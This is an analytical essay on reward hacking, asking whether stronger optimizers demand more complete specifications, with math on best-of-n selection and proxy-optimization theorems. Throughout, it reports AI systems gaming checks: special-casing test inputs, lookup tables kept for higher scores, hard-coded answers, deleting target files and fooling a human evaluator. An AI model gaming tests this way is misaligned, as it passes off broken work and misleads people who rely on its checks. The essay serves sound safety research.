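# Whether stronger optimizers need more complete specifications to stay safe

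## The argument and what a complete specification would be

Software now checks much of the work that AI systems produce, especially code. An expert specifies once what counts as correct, often as a set of tests, and a machine runs those tests on every program. This takes far less work than having the expert read each program. One argument in AI safety is that this advantage shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model is better at finding wrong answers that still pass, so experts have to keep making the tests more complete just to maintain the same level of safety.

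*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) contains a small example of what can go wrong. Wu and colleagues gave five AI models 100 programming-contest problems in each of four programming languages and showed them all the tests. On one problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked out a rule that was nearly right, then found a test that contradicted it. It left the faulty rule in place and added a check that printed the expected answer for that exact input. This happened in only two of the 2,000 runs, both on the same problem. The prompt had told the models that these were the only tests the user cared about. Wu and colleagues think this is realistic, because programmers let an agent see their tests and tell it to keep going until they all pass.

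Programmers use *special-casing* to mean writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes two ways an agent can do this. It can copy the expected answers from the file of test cases, or it can copy a worked example from the problem statement without opening any file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also counts code that branches on file paths or on the names of test data. To check for special-casing, *TestJack* (2026) recommends changing the suspicious input slightly and seeing whether the program still gets it right.

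A program can also consist entirely of special cases. *SpecBench* (2026) describes one that was in effect a lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the *held-out tests*, which are tests of the same task that the model never sees. AIDE, the agent software in that experiment, kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

A *specification* is a written statement of what counts as acceptable work, whether in words, tests, formal logic or a scoring function. A *check* is the procedure that applies the specification to a piece of work and passes, fails or scores it. In the contest problems, the specification was a set of inputs with their expected outputs, and the check was a script that ran the program and compared its outputs with the expected ones. The *gap* is the set of outcomes that a check accepts but the person who wrote it would reject. A *false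 pass* is work that passes the check but is wrong.

An agent can produce a false pass without any trickery. In another *SpecBench* task, an agent built a database program with separate code for each feature of the query language SQL. Each piece passed the tests for its own feature, but the program broke when a query combined several features. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones, and *SpecBench* does not class this as deliberate. *Reward hacking* is a narrower category, in which the agent scores well by a route that the designer did not intend. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, quoted by Taucher (2025) on a programmers' forum, describes it as a way of scoring that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose". Someone who relies on the check gets a broken program either way, but the difference matters for predicting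 what a better model would do. A model that programs better would probably have made the SQL features work together, but it would still have a reason to use a lookup table as long as that scored well.

Checks can also be too strict. An *over-strict check* rejects some correct work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, includes a contest problem that asks for a pair of positive integers (A, M) with a certain property. For the input N = 1, every pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that pair. All three commercial agents in the study hard-coded answers far more often on the nine problems with this kind of fault than on the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because hard-coding can pass these tests when honest work cannot.

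### Specifying a sorting function

Sorting a list of numbers is one of the simplest programming tasks, but writing down what it means still takes several attempts. *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a programming tutorial from F# for Fun and Profit, goes through these attempts with an imaginary malicious programmer who will write anything except a working sort. If the input is [3, 1, 2, 1], the correct output is [1, 1, 2, 3].

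The obvious first specification for a sorting program is that its output is in order. An empty list satisfies this, since it has no two neighbours in the wrong order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case involving GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

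So the specification needs a second clause requiring the output to have the same length as the input. This clause catches honest mistakes, so it is useful even without an optimizer. For example, a beginners' tutorial for PropEr, a testing tool for the programming language Erlang, contains a sorting function that accidentally drops duplicates. It would turn the example into [1, 2, 3], which is in order but too short. However, [0, 0, 0, 0] still satisfies both clauses, as does the output of the tutorial's malicious programmer, who repeats the first element instead.

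The third clause is that the output has the same elements as the input, and here the wording matters. The University of Maryland's *Property-Based Testing*, a course page, asks for ascending order, equal length and elements that are present in both lists. Read literally, those three conditions accept [1, 2, 3, 3]. What the author wants is for each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of length $n$, that gives

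$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{count}(v, y) = \mathrm{count}(v, x) \ \text{ for every value } v.$$

The length clause is now redundant, because equal counts imply equal lengths. The specification allows exactly one output for each list of integers, because the smallest element must come first, then the smallest of what remains, and so on.

Completing the specification took some work even in a tutorial. The author first checked that the output had the same elements as the input by listing every permutation of the input, which for ten items means 3,628,800 lists, and the test never finished. Sorting both lists and comparing them wouldn't have helped, because the sorting function was what was being tested. The author eventually wrote a separate comparison function, which was much longer than the ordering test it supplemented.

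Tests can also miss violations of a complete specification. The tutorial's testing tool tries each property on 100 random lists, so a function that goes wrong only on lists containing one particular large number would almost certainly pass. The malicious programmer does something similar against an earlier version of the test, which always put the smallest possible integer at the end of the list. He passes all 100 trials with a function that looks for that integer, moves it to the front, and leaves every other list unsorted.

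The two conditions limit only what the function returns, not how long it takes, how much memory it uses or what else it does. A function that tries permutations until it finds a sorted one satisfies them, and so does a function that sorts the list and then deletes a folder. Each new concern needs its own clause, which can have its own gap. In one project that Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. In another, the check compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. The returned list may also need another condition if its items are records instead of numbers. *Property testing*, a programmer's blog post, points out that a stable sort must keep records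 with equal keys in their original order.

A specification of sorting can therefore be complete only relative to a stated list of things its author cares about. A *complete specification* is one with no gap relative to that list. The two conditions above are complete if the list contains only the result for integers, and badly incomplete if it also includes the contents of the disk.

Experts leave things off the list because they don't think to write down what they take for granted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a case from nuclear fusion in which a team trained a neural network to keep the plasma in a reactor stable by controlling its magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, partly by using coils that served a different purpose, but this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. No engineer would have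 used those coils that way, which is presumably why nobody had thought to rule it out.

### Why a written check promises flat costs

People accept gaps in specifications because expert judgment is expensive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason developers train models against a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for the true one. Unit tests for code are a common proxy. Gabor and colleagues also had to limit human review. They reviewed 27 flagged problems by hand but found it infeasible to read everything their automated judge had marked as legitimate.

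The economics are simple. Let $S$ be the *specification effort*, the expert hours that go into writing, auditing and repairing the specification, let $N$ be the number of pieces of work it judges, and let $m$ be the expert hours spent on each piece individually. Then

$$\text{checking cost per piece} = \frac{S}{N} + m.$$

When a machine applies the specification, $m$ is close to zero. For illustration, suppose a specification takes 40 hours to write and is used to judge 10,000 programs. That is about 14 seconds of expert time per program. If an expert instead read each program for half an hour, the total would be 5,000 hours. A longer or cleverer program takes an expert longer to read, but the machine can run the same tests on it without any expert time. The expert time needed to check each program should therefore stay flat as models improve and their output becomes harder to follow.

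The low effort per program depends on $S$ staying the same. If a stronger generation of models needs a specification that takes 400 hours, and the number of programs hasn't grown, the effort rises to about two and a half minutes per program. That is still far less than the half hour it takes to read one, so specification effort could rise a great deal before anyone would go back to reading. If the number of programs also grew tenfold, the effort per program wouldn't change.

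### The argument in five premises

Here, an *optimizer* is any process that searches for outcomes that score well on an objective. Training, repeated sampling from a model, and an agent working on a task are all optimizers in this sense.

1. Any affordable check accepts some wrong work.
2. With the check fixed, a stronger optimizer is likelier to deliver a false pass.
3. Some false passes are dangerous and not merely poor work.
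4. No remedy cheaper than a fuller specification is enough.
5. Fuller specifications take expert effort.

Therefore, flat checking costs require specification effort that rises with capability.

The conclusion means that if experts are to stay out of the individual pieces of work, they must either put more and more hours into the specification or accept more danger. It gives no rate for the increase in hours, so doubling the effort with each generation of models would satisfy it, as would adding an afternoon a year.

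### What DeepMind's researchers claimed in 2020

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a blog post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, is an early statement of the idea. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, the designer wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

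If the specification is slightly wrong, they argue, a very good reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, might find an intricate solution far from what the designer wanted. A poorer algorithm would not find that solution and would end up closer to the designer's intention. So correct specification, they write, "can become more important for achieving the desired outcome as RL algorithms improve". They add that researchers' ability to specify tasks correctly has to keep up with agents' ability to find novel solutions.

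This claim is weaker than the five-premise argument. It is hedged with "might" and "can", and it is about how much correctness matters, with no estimate of how many hours it takes to get a specification right. Their "task specification" includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the scoring rule, so one could improve it without writing a longer document. They also don't assert premise 4, that no easier method will work. They suggest learning the reward from human feedback instead of trying to cover every corner case, on the grounds that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. They grant that this can fail too. One simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

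Six years later Krakovna co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, which mostly drops the hedge: "the more capable an optimizer becomes, the less we can rely on typical constraints". Dharna and colleagues say their anecdotes suggest this, and their evidence is 26 cases that they picked for being surprising.

### Where the disagreement is

Premise 1 is close to a truism. A check that takes less work than full expert judgment has to leave something out, so it gives the same verdict to two pieces of work that differ only in what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues formalize this as the proxy gap, $\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, where $r^\star(x,y)$ is the true value of output $y$ for prompt $x$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the proxy score. They attribute the gap to compression, since the score reduces many features of the work to one number and can therefore be the same for a valid proof and a fabricated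 one. Adding tests reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general.

There are exceptions, but they don't help much. A check that rejects everything accepts no wrong work, but it is useless. A specification can be complete if the list of concerns is narrow enough, such as only whether a function sorts integers correctly, and a mathematical proof that the function meets that specification leaves no gap. Hardly anyone who commissions real work has a list that narrow. Premise 1 is both safe and weak because it doesn't specify how large the gap is or how often work falls in it.

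The argument depends most on premise 2, that a stronger optimizer is more likely to deliver a false pass. One anecdote in *AI Finds A Way* fits this premise well. Researchers trained an agent on NetHack, a dungeon game, to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent reached an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, and monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which the reward function counted as success. Earlier algorithms on the same task had never found the trick, and the researchers guessed that theirs did because it searched better.

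That shows a stronger search can reach a false pass that weaker ones miss. It doesn't show whether false passes become more likely overall, because a stronger model also gets better at finding the honest solution. GPT-5.5 added its guard only after its rule had failed a test, and a model with the right rule would not have needed one. In *SpecBench*, weaker models did substantially worse on the held-out tests than stronger models with about the same visible scores, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. A weak model also often fails the check openly, which does no harm, so a better model can produce more false passes per attempt but fewer per accepted program, which is the rate that matters to someone using accepted work.

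Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the work affects. A wrong answer to a contest problem hurts nobody. The fusion controller came closer to causing real damage because its specification left out a safety concern. A larger gap alone would not have had that effect.

The same case poses a problem for premise 4. After the physicists complained, the team removed the controller's access to the extra coils and retrained it, rather than adding a theory of mechanical strain to the objective. It still controlled the plasma. This change could be called a fuller specification or an easier alternative to one, depending partly on the definition, but it can't have taken many expert hours. If restrictions of this kind generally suffice, premise 4 is false and the argument fails, even if the earlier premises are true.

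As for premise 5, some missing clauses are easy to add once somebody notices them. The Lego task needs two: the top face of the red block must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. In other tasks, repairs leave further gaps. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and used a well-tested energy model as the objective. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, the search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. The conclusion depends on this second pattern, in which each repaired specification still has a gap that a better optimizer can find. It also depends on repairs taking expert time, which they would no longer do if models could reliably write and audit the missing clauses.

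## What makes an optimizer stronger

According to Premise 2, a stronger optimizer is more likely to produce a false pass when the check stays the same. Whether that is true depends on what "stronger" means, and it can mean at least five things.

- More selection: someone draws more answers from the same model and keeps the one that scores best on the check. Researchers call this *best-of-n*, where n is the number of answers drawn.
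- More training against the check: a developer uses the check's results to change the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more common.
- More general competence: the model is better at the work, and would be even if nobody ever ran the check.
- More reach: the model has more tools, or permission to do more with them.
- More readiness to use a gap: once the model has noticed that a wrong answer would pass, it is likelier to submit it.

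A new commercial model often brings several of these at once, but they can also change separately. Drawing 1,000 answers from a weak model adds a lot of selection but no competence. An agent that gains permission to edit files has more reach but writes code no better than before. Readiness may depend on a single sentence in the prompt. GPT-5.5 special-cased its contest problem after Wu and colleagues told it that the visible tests were the only ones the user cared about. The model might have behaved differently if they had asked for a program that works on every input.

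### Measuring selection

Optimization pressure is how far selection by a proxy has moved a model's outputs from what the unselected model would produce. Researchers often measure it with *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions and comes in units called nats. To calculate it, take an answer that survived selection and divide its probability under selection by its probability under the original model. Then take the natural logarithm, and average over all the answers that selection might produce. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the selected one,

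$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The result is zero if selection changes nothing. It is one nat if selection discards some answers and makes each of the others $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely.

Best-of-n has a simple formula, assuming that no two answers tie. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For an answer drawn at random, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so that is the ratio inside the logarithm. The average of $\ln u$ for the best answer is $-1/n$, which gives

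$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base policy is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats, only about four more than for n = 1,000 despite sixty times as many samples.

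*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws.

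A check that only passes or fails answers limits how much optimization pressure selection can apply. If a fraction $s$ of answers pass, keeping only those gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/s)$ from the original distribution, and further sampling can't raise it. A check with fine-grained scores allows much more pressure, because there may always be a rarer answer with a higher score.

KL divergence is less useful for comparing different kinds of optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized language models against a learned scoring model, and used the score from a larger model, standing in for human judgement, as the true score. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve the true score, and far more before the true score began to fall. A model can change in ways unrelated to the score it is optimized for, which adds KL without optimizing that score any further. A small, well-aimed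 change can optimize the score heavily while adding little KL.

The amount of searching is no better a measure of strength. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a long search may only be an inefficient one. Some failures also need very little optimization. In the post's example, the goal is to get the water in a cup as near the top as possible. Going too far could make the cup overflow, but an optimizer might also break the cup by moving it next to a wall to catch more water. The second failure is possible only because the optimizer's reach includes moving the cup.

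A model can also become more competent without exploiting the check more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same scoring model. The larger one did better overall, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL for both sizes, and the gap between the proxy score and the true score was nearly identical. They had thought a larger model might over-optimize faster. The comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about current agents, which can read a test file and work out what would pass.

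### Retrying until an answer passes

The simplest kind of selection is to keep asking the model until an answer passes. Suppose that the tries are independent, and that each has probability $c$ of producing correct work that passes and probability $f$ of producing a false pass. Otherwise the check rejects the answer and the model tries again. The probability that the first pass comes on try $k$ and is false is $(1-c-f)^{k-1}f$. Adding this up over all $k$ gives

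$$\text{share of false passes among accepted answers} = \frac{f}{c+f}.$$

Limiting the number of tries doesn't change the share of passing results that are false passes. With at most $N$ tries, the chance of ending up with a false pass is $\frac{f}{c+f}\left(1-(1-c-f)^N\right)$, and the chance of ending up with correct work is $\frac{c}{c+f}\left(1-(1-c-f)^N\right)$. Both contain the factor $1-(1-c-f)^N$, so it cancels out of the share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same ratio for a system that draws a fixed number of answers and picks at random among those that pass.

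Some made-up numbers show how this works:

| Task and model | c | f | False share of accepted answers | Chance of a false pass in 1 try | Chance of a false pass within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 0.60 | 0.03 | 4.8% | 3% | 4.8% |
| Same task, more competent model | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Very hard task | 0.02 | 0.03 | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Impossible task | 0 | 0.03 | 100% | 3% | 95% |

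On a routine task, a more competent model makes accepted work safer, and unlimited retries do little harm. On a very hard task, most of the work that passes is wrong. On an impossible task, all of it is wrong, and retrying only raises the chance that something passes. An over-strict check can have the same effect on a possible task, because it pushes $c$ towards zero. This happened with the contest problem in *EvilGenie* whose test accepted only one of many correct pairs.

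So premise 2 can be false for a fixed set of tasks and still hold in practice. If people give a better model harder work, $c$ may be no higher on the new tasks than on the old ones, and the false share could stay the same or rise.

A better model's mistakes may also be harder to catch. Iyengar reports that, on three coding benchmarks, wrong answers from more capable models passed more often. Suppose, for example, that every correct answer passes. One model is right half the time, and 10% of its wrong answers pass, so $c$ is 0.50, $f$ is 0.05 and the false share is 9.1%. A better model is right 90% of the time, and 30% of its wrong answers pass. Its mistakes are three times as likely to pass, but it makes so few that the false share falls to 3.2%. More than 90% of its mistakes would have to pass before its false share exceeded the weaker model's.

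The weakest assumption is that the tries are independent. A coding agent usually sees which tests failed and changes its program in response. This can raise $c$, because the agent fixes real bugs, but it can also raise $f$, because the agent learns what output each test expects. Even on a very hard task, an agent that can read every expected output can always write a lookup table if it is inclined to.

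### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used real models to measure the share of programs that passed their tests but were wrong. At the time, many researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying again until its code passed the tests. The study used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It checked programs with the original tests, then used much larger extended test suites to find which of the passing programs were wrong. On HumanEval, it drew at least 200 programs per problem from most of the models.

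The share of false passes rose almost linearly as models got weaker, across several model families. Even with unlimited tries, the accepted programs from some weaker models were correct less often than programs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote in a single try with no check. This is evidence against premise 2 if "stronger" means more competent. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false passes, and the errors they describe look like ordinary bad programming. One function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into integers, and another sorted number words but dropped the duplicates.

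More selection had the opposite effect, and the false share rose with the number of tries. It rose even though $f/(c+f)$ doesn't depend on the number of tries, because the problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones in the first few tries, so later tries are mostly on hard problems, where a larger share of what passes is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with numbers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They assume that 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 3.6% of accepted programs are wrong on easy problems and 63% on hard ones. Among all programs accepted on the first try, 16% are wrong. After one rejection, 83% of the remaining problems are hard, so 42% of the programs accepted on the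 second try are wrong. On the third try the share is 58%, so if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should stop after two tries, even if computing is free.

In the experiment, Stroebl and colleagues varied the penalty for a false pass. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At high enough penalties it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using. False passes rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. The models wrote one short function at a time, so the results are evidence about selection and competence but not about reach or readiness.

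### Keeping the highest score

If an optimizer accepts the first answer that passes, the chance that the answer is wrong depends on the share of all passing answers that are wrong. If it instead draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, Iyengar proves that, as the number of draws grows, the chance depends on the share of answers at the very top of the scale that are wrong.

Suppose that a check scores answers out of 10 and that 8 is a pass. On each draw, a model has a 70% chance of giving a correct answer that scores 8 or 9, and a one in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer that scores 10. All other answers fail. Someone who accepts the first pass gets a wrong answer about once in 700 times. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring answer gets a wrong one 1% of the time with 10 draws, 63% of the time with 1,000, and nearly always with 10,000. The model and the check are the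 same throughout. If only correct answers could score 10, the same selection would remove almost all errors.

More selection can therefore make a scored check much safer or much more dangerous, depending on which answers score highest. The lookup table in *SpecBench* is an example of the danger, since AIDE kept it for its higher score. This dependence on the top-scoring answers is partly why an average error rate is a poor guide to a check that someone intends to optimize against. An error that occurs in 0.1% of draws would hardly show up in an ordinary audit, even if those draws scored highest.

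### More reach in automatic program repair

Researchers on automatic program repair encountered a similar problem before language models could write useful code. Their systems take a faulty program and a set of tests, try many small edits, and return the first patch that passes every test. GenProg, the system that produced the empty list instead of a sorted one, was an early example. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied what happens when such a system is allowed to make more kinds of edits.

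Long and Rinard used two systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. Both systems search the same patches but try them in a different order. SPR follows rules its designers wrote by hand, and Prophet uses a statistical model of what correct human patches look like. They varied how many program statements the systems could change, from 100 up to 2,000, and whether the systems could write more complex conditions and expressions. This gave 16 search spaces per defect, or 1,104 in all.

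Correct patches were very rare. For 45 of the defects, no search space contained one, and no defect had more than four. In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed every test outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was typically in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to its 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any of the other programs had. This supports the idea that fuller specifications filter out false passes, although many wrong patches still passed all of PHP's tests.

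Widening the search brought correct patches for five more defects within reach, raising the total from 19 to 24. But Prophet did worse on those 24 defects:

| Prophet's result on 24 defects | Standard search space | Widest search space |
|---|---|---|
| First passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 7 | 11 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

Part of the decline occurs because a larger space takes longer to search. A narrower comparison on PHP excludes this effect. For 13 defects, the standard space already contained a correct patch, and Prophet always found some passing patch in time. When Long and Rinard let it write more complex conditions, correct first patches fell from ten to seven and wrong ones rose from three to six. The tests, the defects and Prophet's method of ranking patches stayed the same, so this is good evidence that reach alone can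 increase false passes, at least for a system that stops at the first pass.

The same experiment also shows that competence can partly make up for an incomplete specification. In the standard search space, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 defects and Prophet's for 15. Prophet was better at identifying correct patches, and it needed no extra tests to do so. A modern agent has both more reach and more knowledge of what correct patches look like than either system had, so the result doesn't settle which has the larger effect today. Extra tools also increase what a specification would have to cover.

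### The compiler precedent

Compilers are an older case of optimizers improving while the text they worked from stayed the same. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also tries to make the program faster. The standard for the C programming language lists some operations as having *undefined behaviour*, meaning that it places no requirement on what happens. Compilers may therefore assume that a program never performs these operations.

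*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from security code. A program is about to write `len` bytes into memory, starting at the address `buf`. If `len` is enormous, `buf + len` can exceed the largest possible address and wrap around to a small one, so the programmer adds the test `buf + len < buf` to catch this. But the C standard leaves that kind of overflow undefined, so the compiler gcc assumes it can't happen, treats the test as always false, and deletes the test. An attacker can then exploit the overflow that the programmer tried to prevent.

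Such code could work for years until a new version of the compiler broke it. Wang and colleagues took six safety tests of this kind, based on real programs, and checked which ones each compiler deleted. The 2001 version of gcc deleted one, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five, although the 2007 version kept one test that the 2006 version had deleted. Another compiler, clang, went from deleting one in 2009 to three in 2013. All 12 compilers in the comparison deleted at least one test.

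Some compilers deleted tests even at their lowest optimization setting, so turning optimization down was not a reliable fix. Wang and colleagues instead built a tool that finds code at risk, and used it to find 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. They estimated that 40% of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in one version of Debian Linux contained such code.

This fits premise 2 well. Programmers had left a gap between what they wrote and what they meant, and only stronger optimizers used it. It also shows that a gap can be harmless for years before it causes trouble, so a specification that worked well with earlier optimizers may still be incomplete.

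Compilers differ from AI systems in at least two ways, though. Compiler writers could point to a written standard and reply that the programmer's code needed fixing. It is harder to blame the request when an AI submits a lookup table as a solution, because anyone who reads the request knows that a lookup table isn't one. Compilers also didn't get better at understanding what programmers wanted as they improved, whereas language models may. In the formula's terms, optimization gave compilers more ways to use the gap without making them more likely to do what the programmer meant.

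Repair is also easier for C than for AI agents, because the C standard lists the undefined operations and a tool can search for them systematically. A programmer can avoid the undefined overflow by comparing `len` with the space remaining in the buffer, and no future compiler that follows the standard can delete that check on the same grounds. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI agent might pass a set of tests without doing the work.

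## Why an incomplete objective can fail under strong optimization

The compiler and program-repair results show premise 2 holding in particular systems. Several mathematical results address more generally what happens to something an objective leaves out as optimization gets stronger. The harm ranges from none to unlimited depending on the assumptions, so what these results imply for a coding agent depends on which assumptions fit it.

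### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by $L$ numbers, called attributes, one for each thing a person values. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes share limited resources, so they can't all be high. The person gives a robot a proxy score that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and always rises with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes this score.

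Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. They prove this by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

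Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible route, in which the system first uses up the spare resources and then takes equally from the two unmentioned attributes.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
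| 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises from 18 to 20, the maximum the resource limit allows, and then falls to 14.1. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding about 0.14 to the proxy score while lowering the true value by nearly 2.

The early rise happens because revenue and engagement quality start out scarce, so resources put into them add more value than the same resources put into diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this rate the sensitivity of an attribute. In the example, an attribute at level $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$, which is 1/6 for revenue at the start and 1/12 for well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and after that the robot keeps moving resources to where they add the least value. Theorem 3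 in their paper generalizes the early rise by showing that small gains in the proxy score are real gains if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing. Without the second condition, the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to argue for updating the proxy as the world changes.

Theorem 1 on its own doesn't imply any harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. A system that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), worth 4, would also end at 14.1, which is an improvement. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, full optimization takes the true value below any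 given level, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose.

The first condition excludes cases like the following. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10, and the true value is their sum. Moving resources from one to the other never changes the total, so optimizing a proxy that includes only the first could drive the second to minus a million without lowering the true value. But if a surplus of one attribute helps less and less as it grows, while a shortage of the other hurts more and more, the same transfer is ruinous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this kind, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the first condition.

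The recommender is presented as a case of Theorem 2, but its losses have a limit. Resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so lowering an attribute further once it is below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. That breaks the model's assumption that less of one attribute always leaves more for the others. The true value therefore stops falling at 14.1, which is bad for the designer but not catastrophic.

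### Objectives that mention everything

Most people who write a proxy try to include everything they care about, at least crudely. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for leaving out such proxies, which respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, analysed a version of the model that includes them.

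In Cross and colleagues' version, the proxy rises with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. The optimizer then reaches a point where no attribute can increase without another falling. There are usually many such points, and they prove that each can be reached by optimizing some proxy of this kind. The worst possible outcome is therefore as bad as the worst of those points. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

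In the recommender example, the outcome depends heavily on the weights. If the proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as heavily as the others, full optimization ends at about (9.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0), which is worth 12.8, less than the 14.1 from leaving out diversity and well-being. If the proxy counts revenue only twice as heavily, the result is worth 18.9, which is better than the starting point. An expert who lists every concern can therefore still write a bad specification, but moderate errors in the weights may do little damage.

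### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Optimization in practice rarely reaches the best possible score, so one might want a guarantee that also holds before that point. Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

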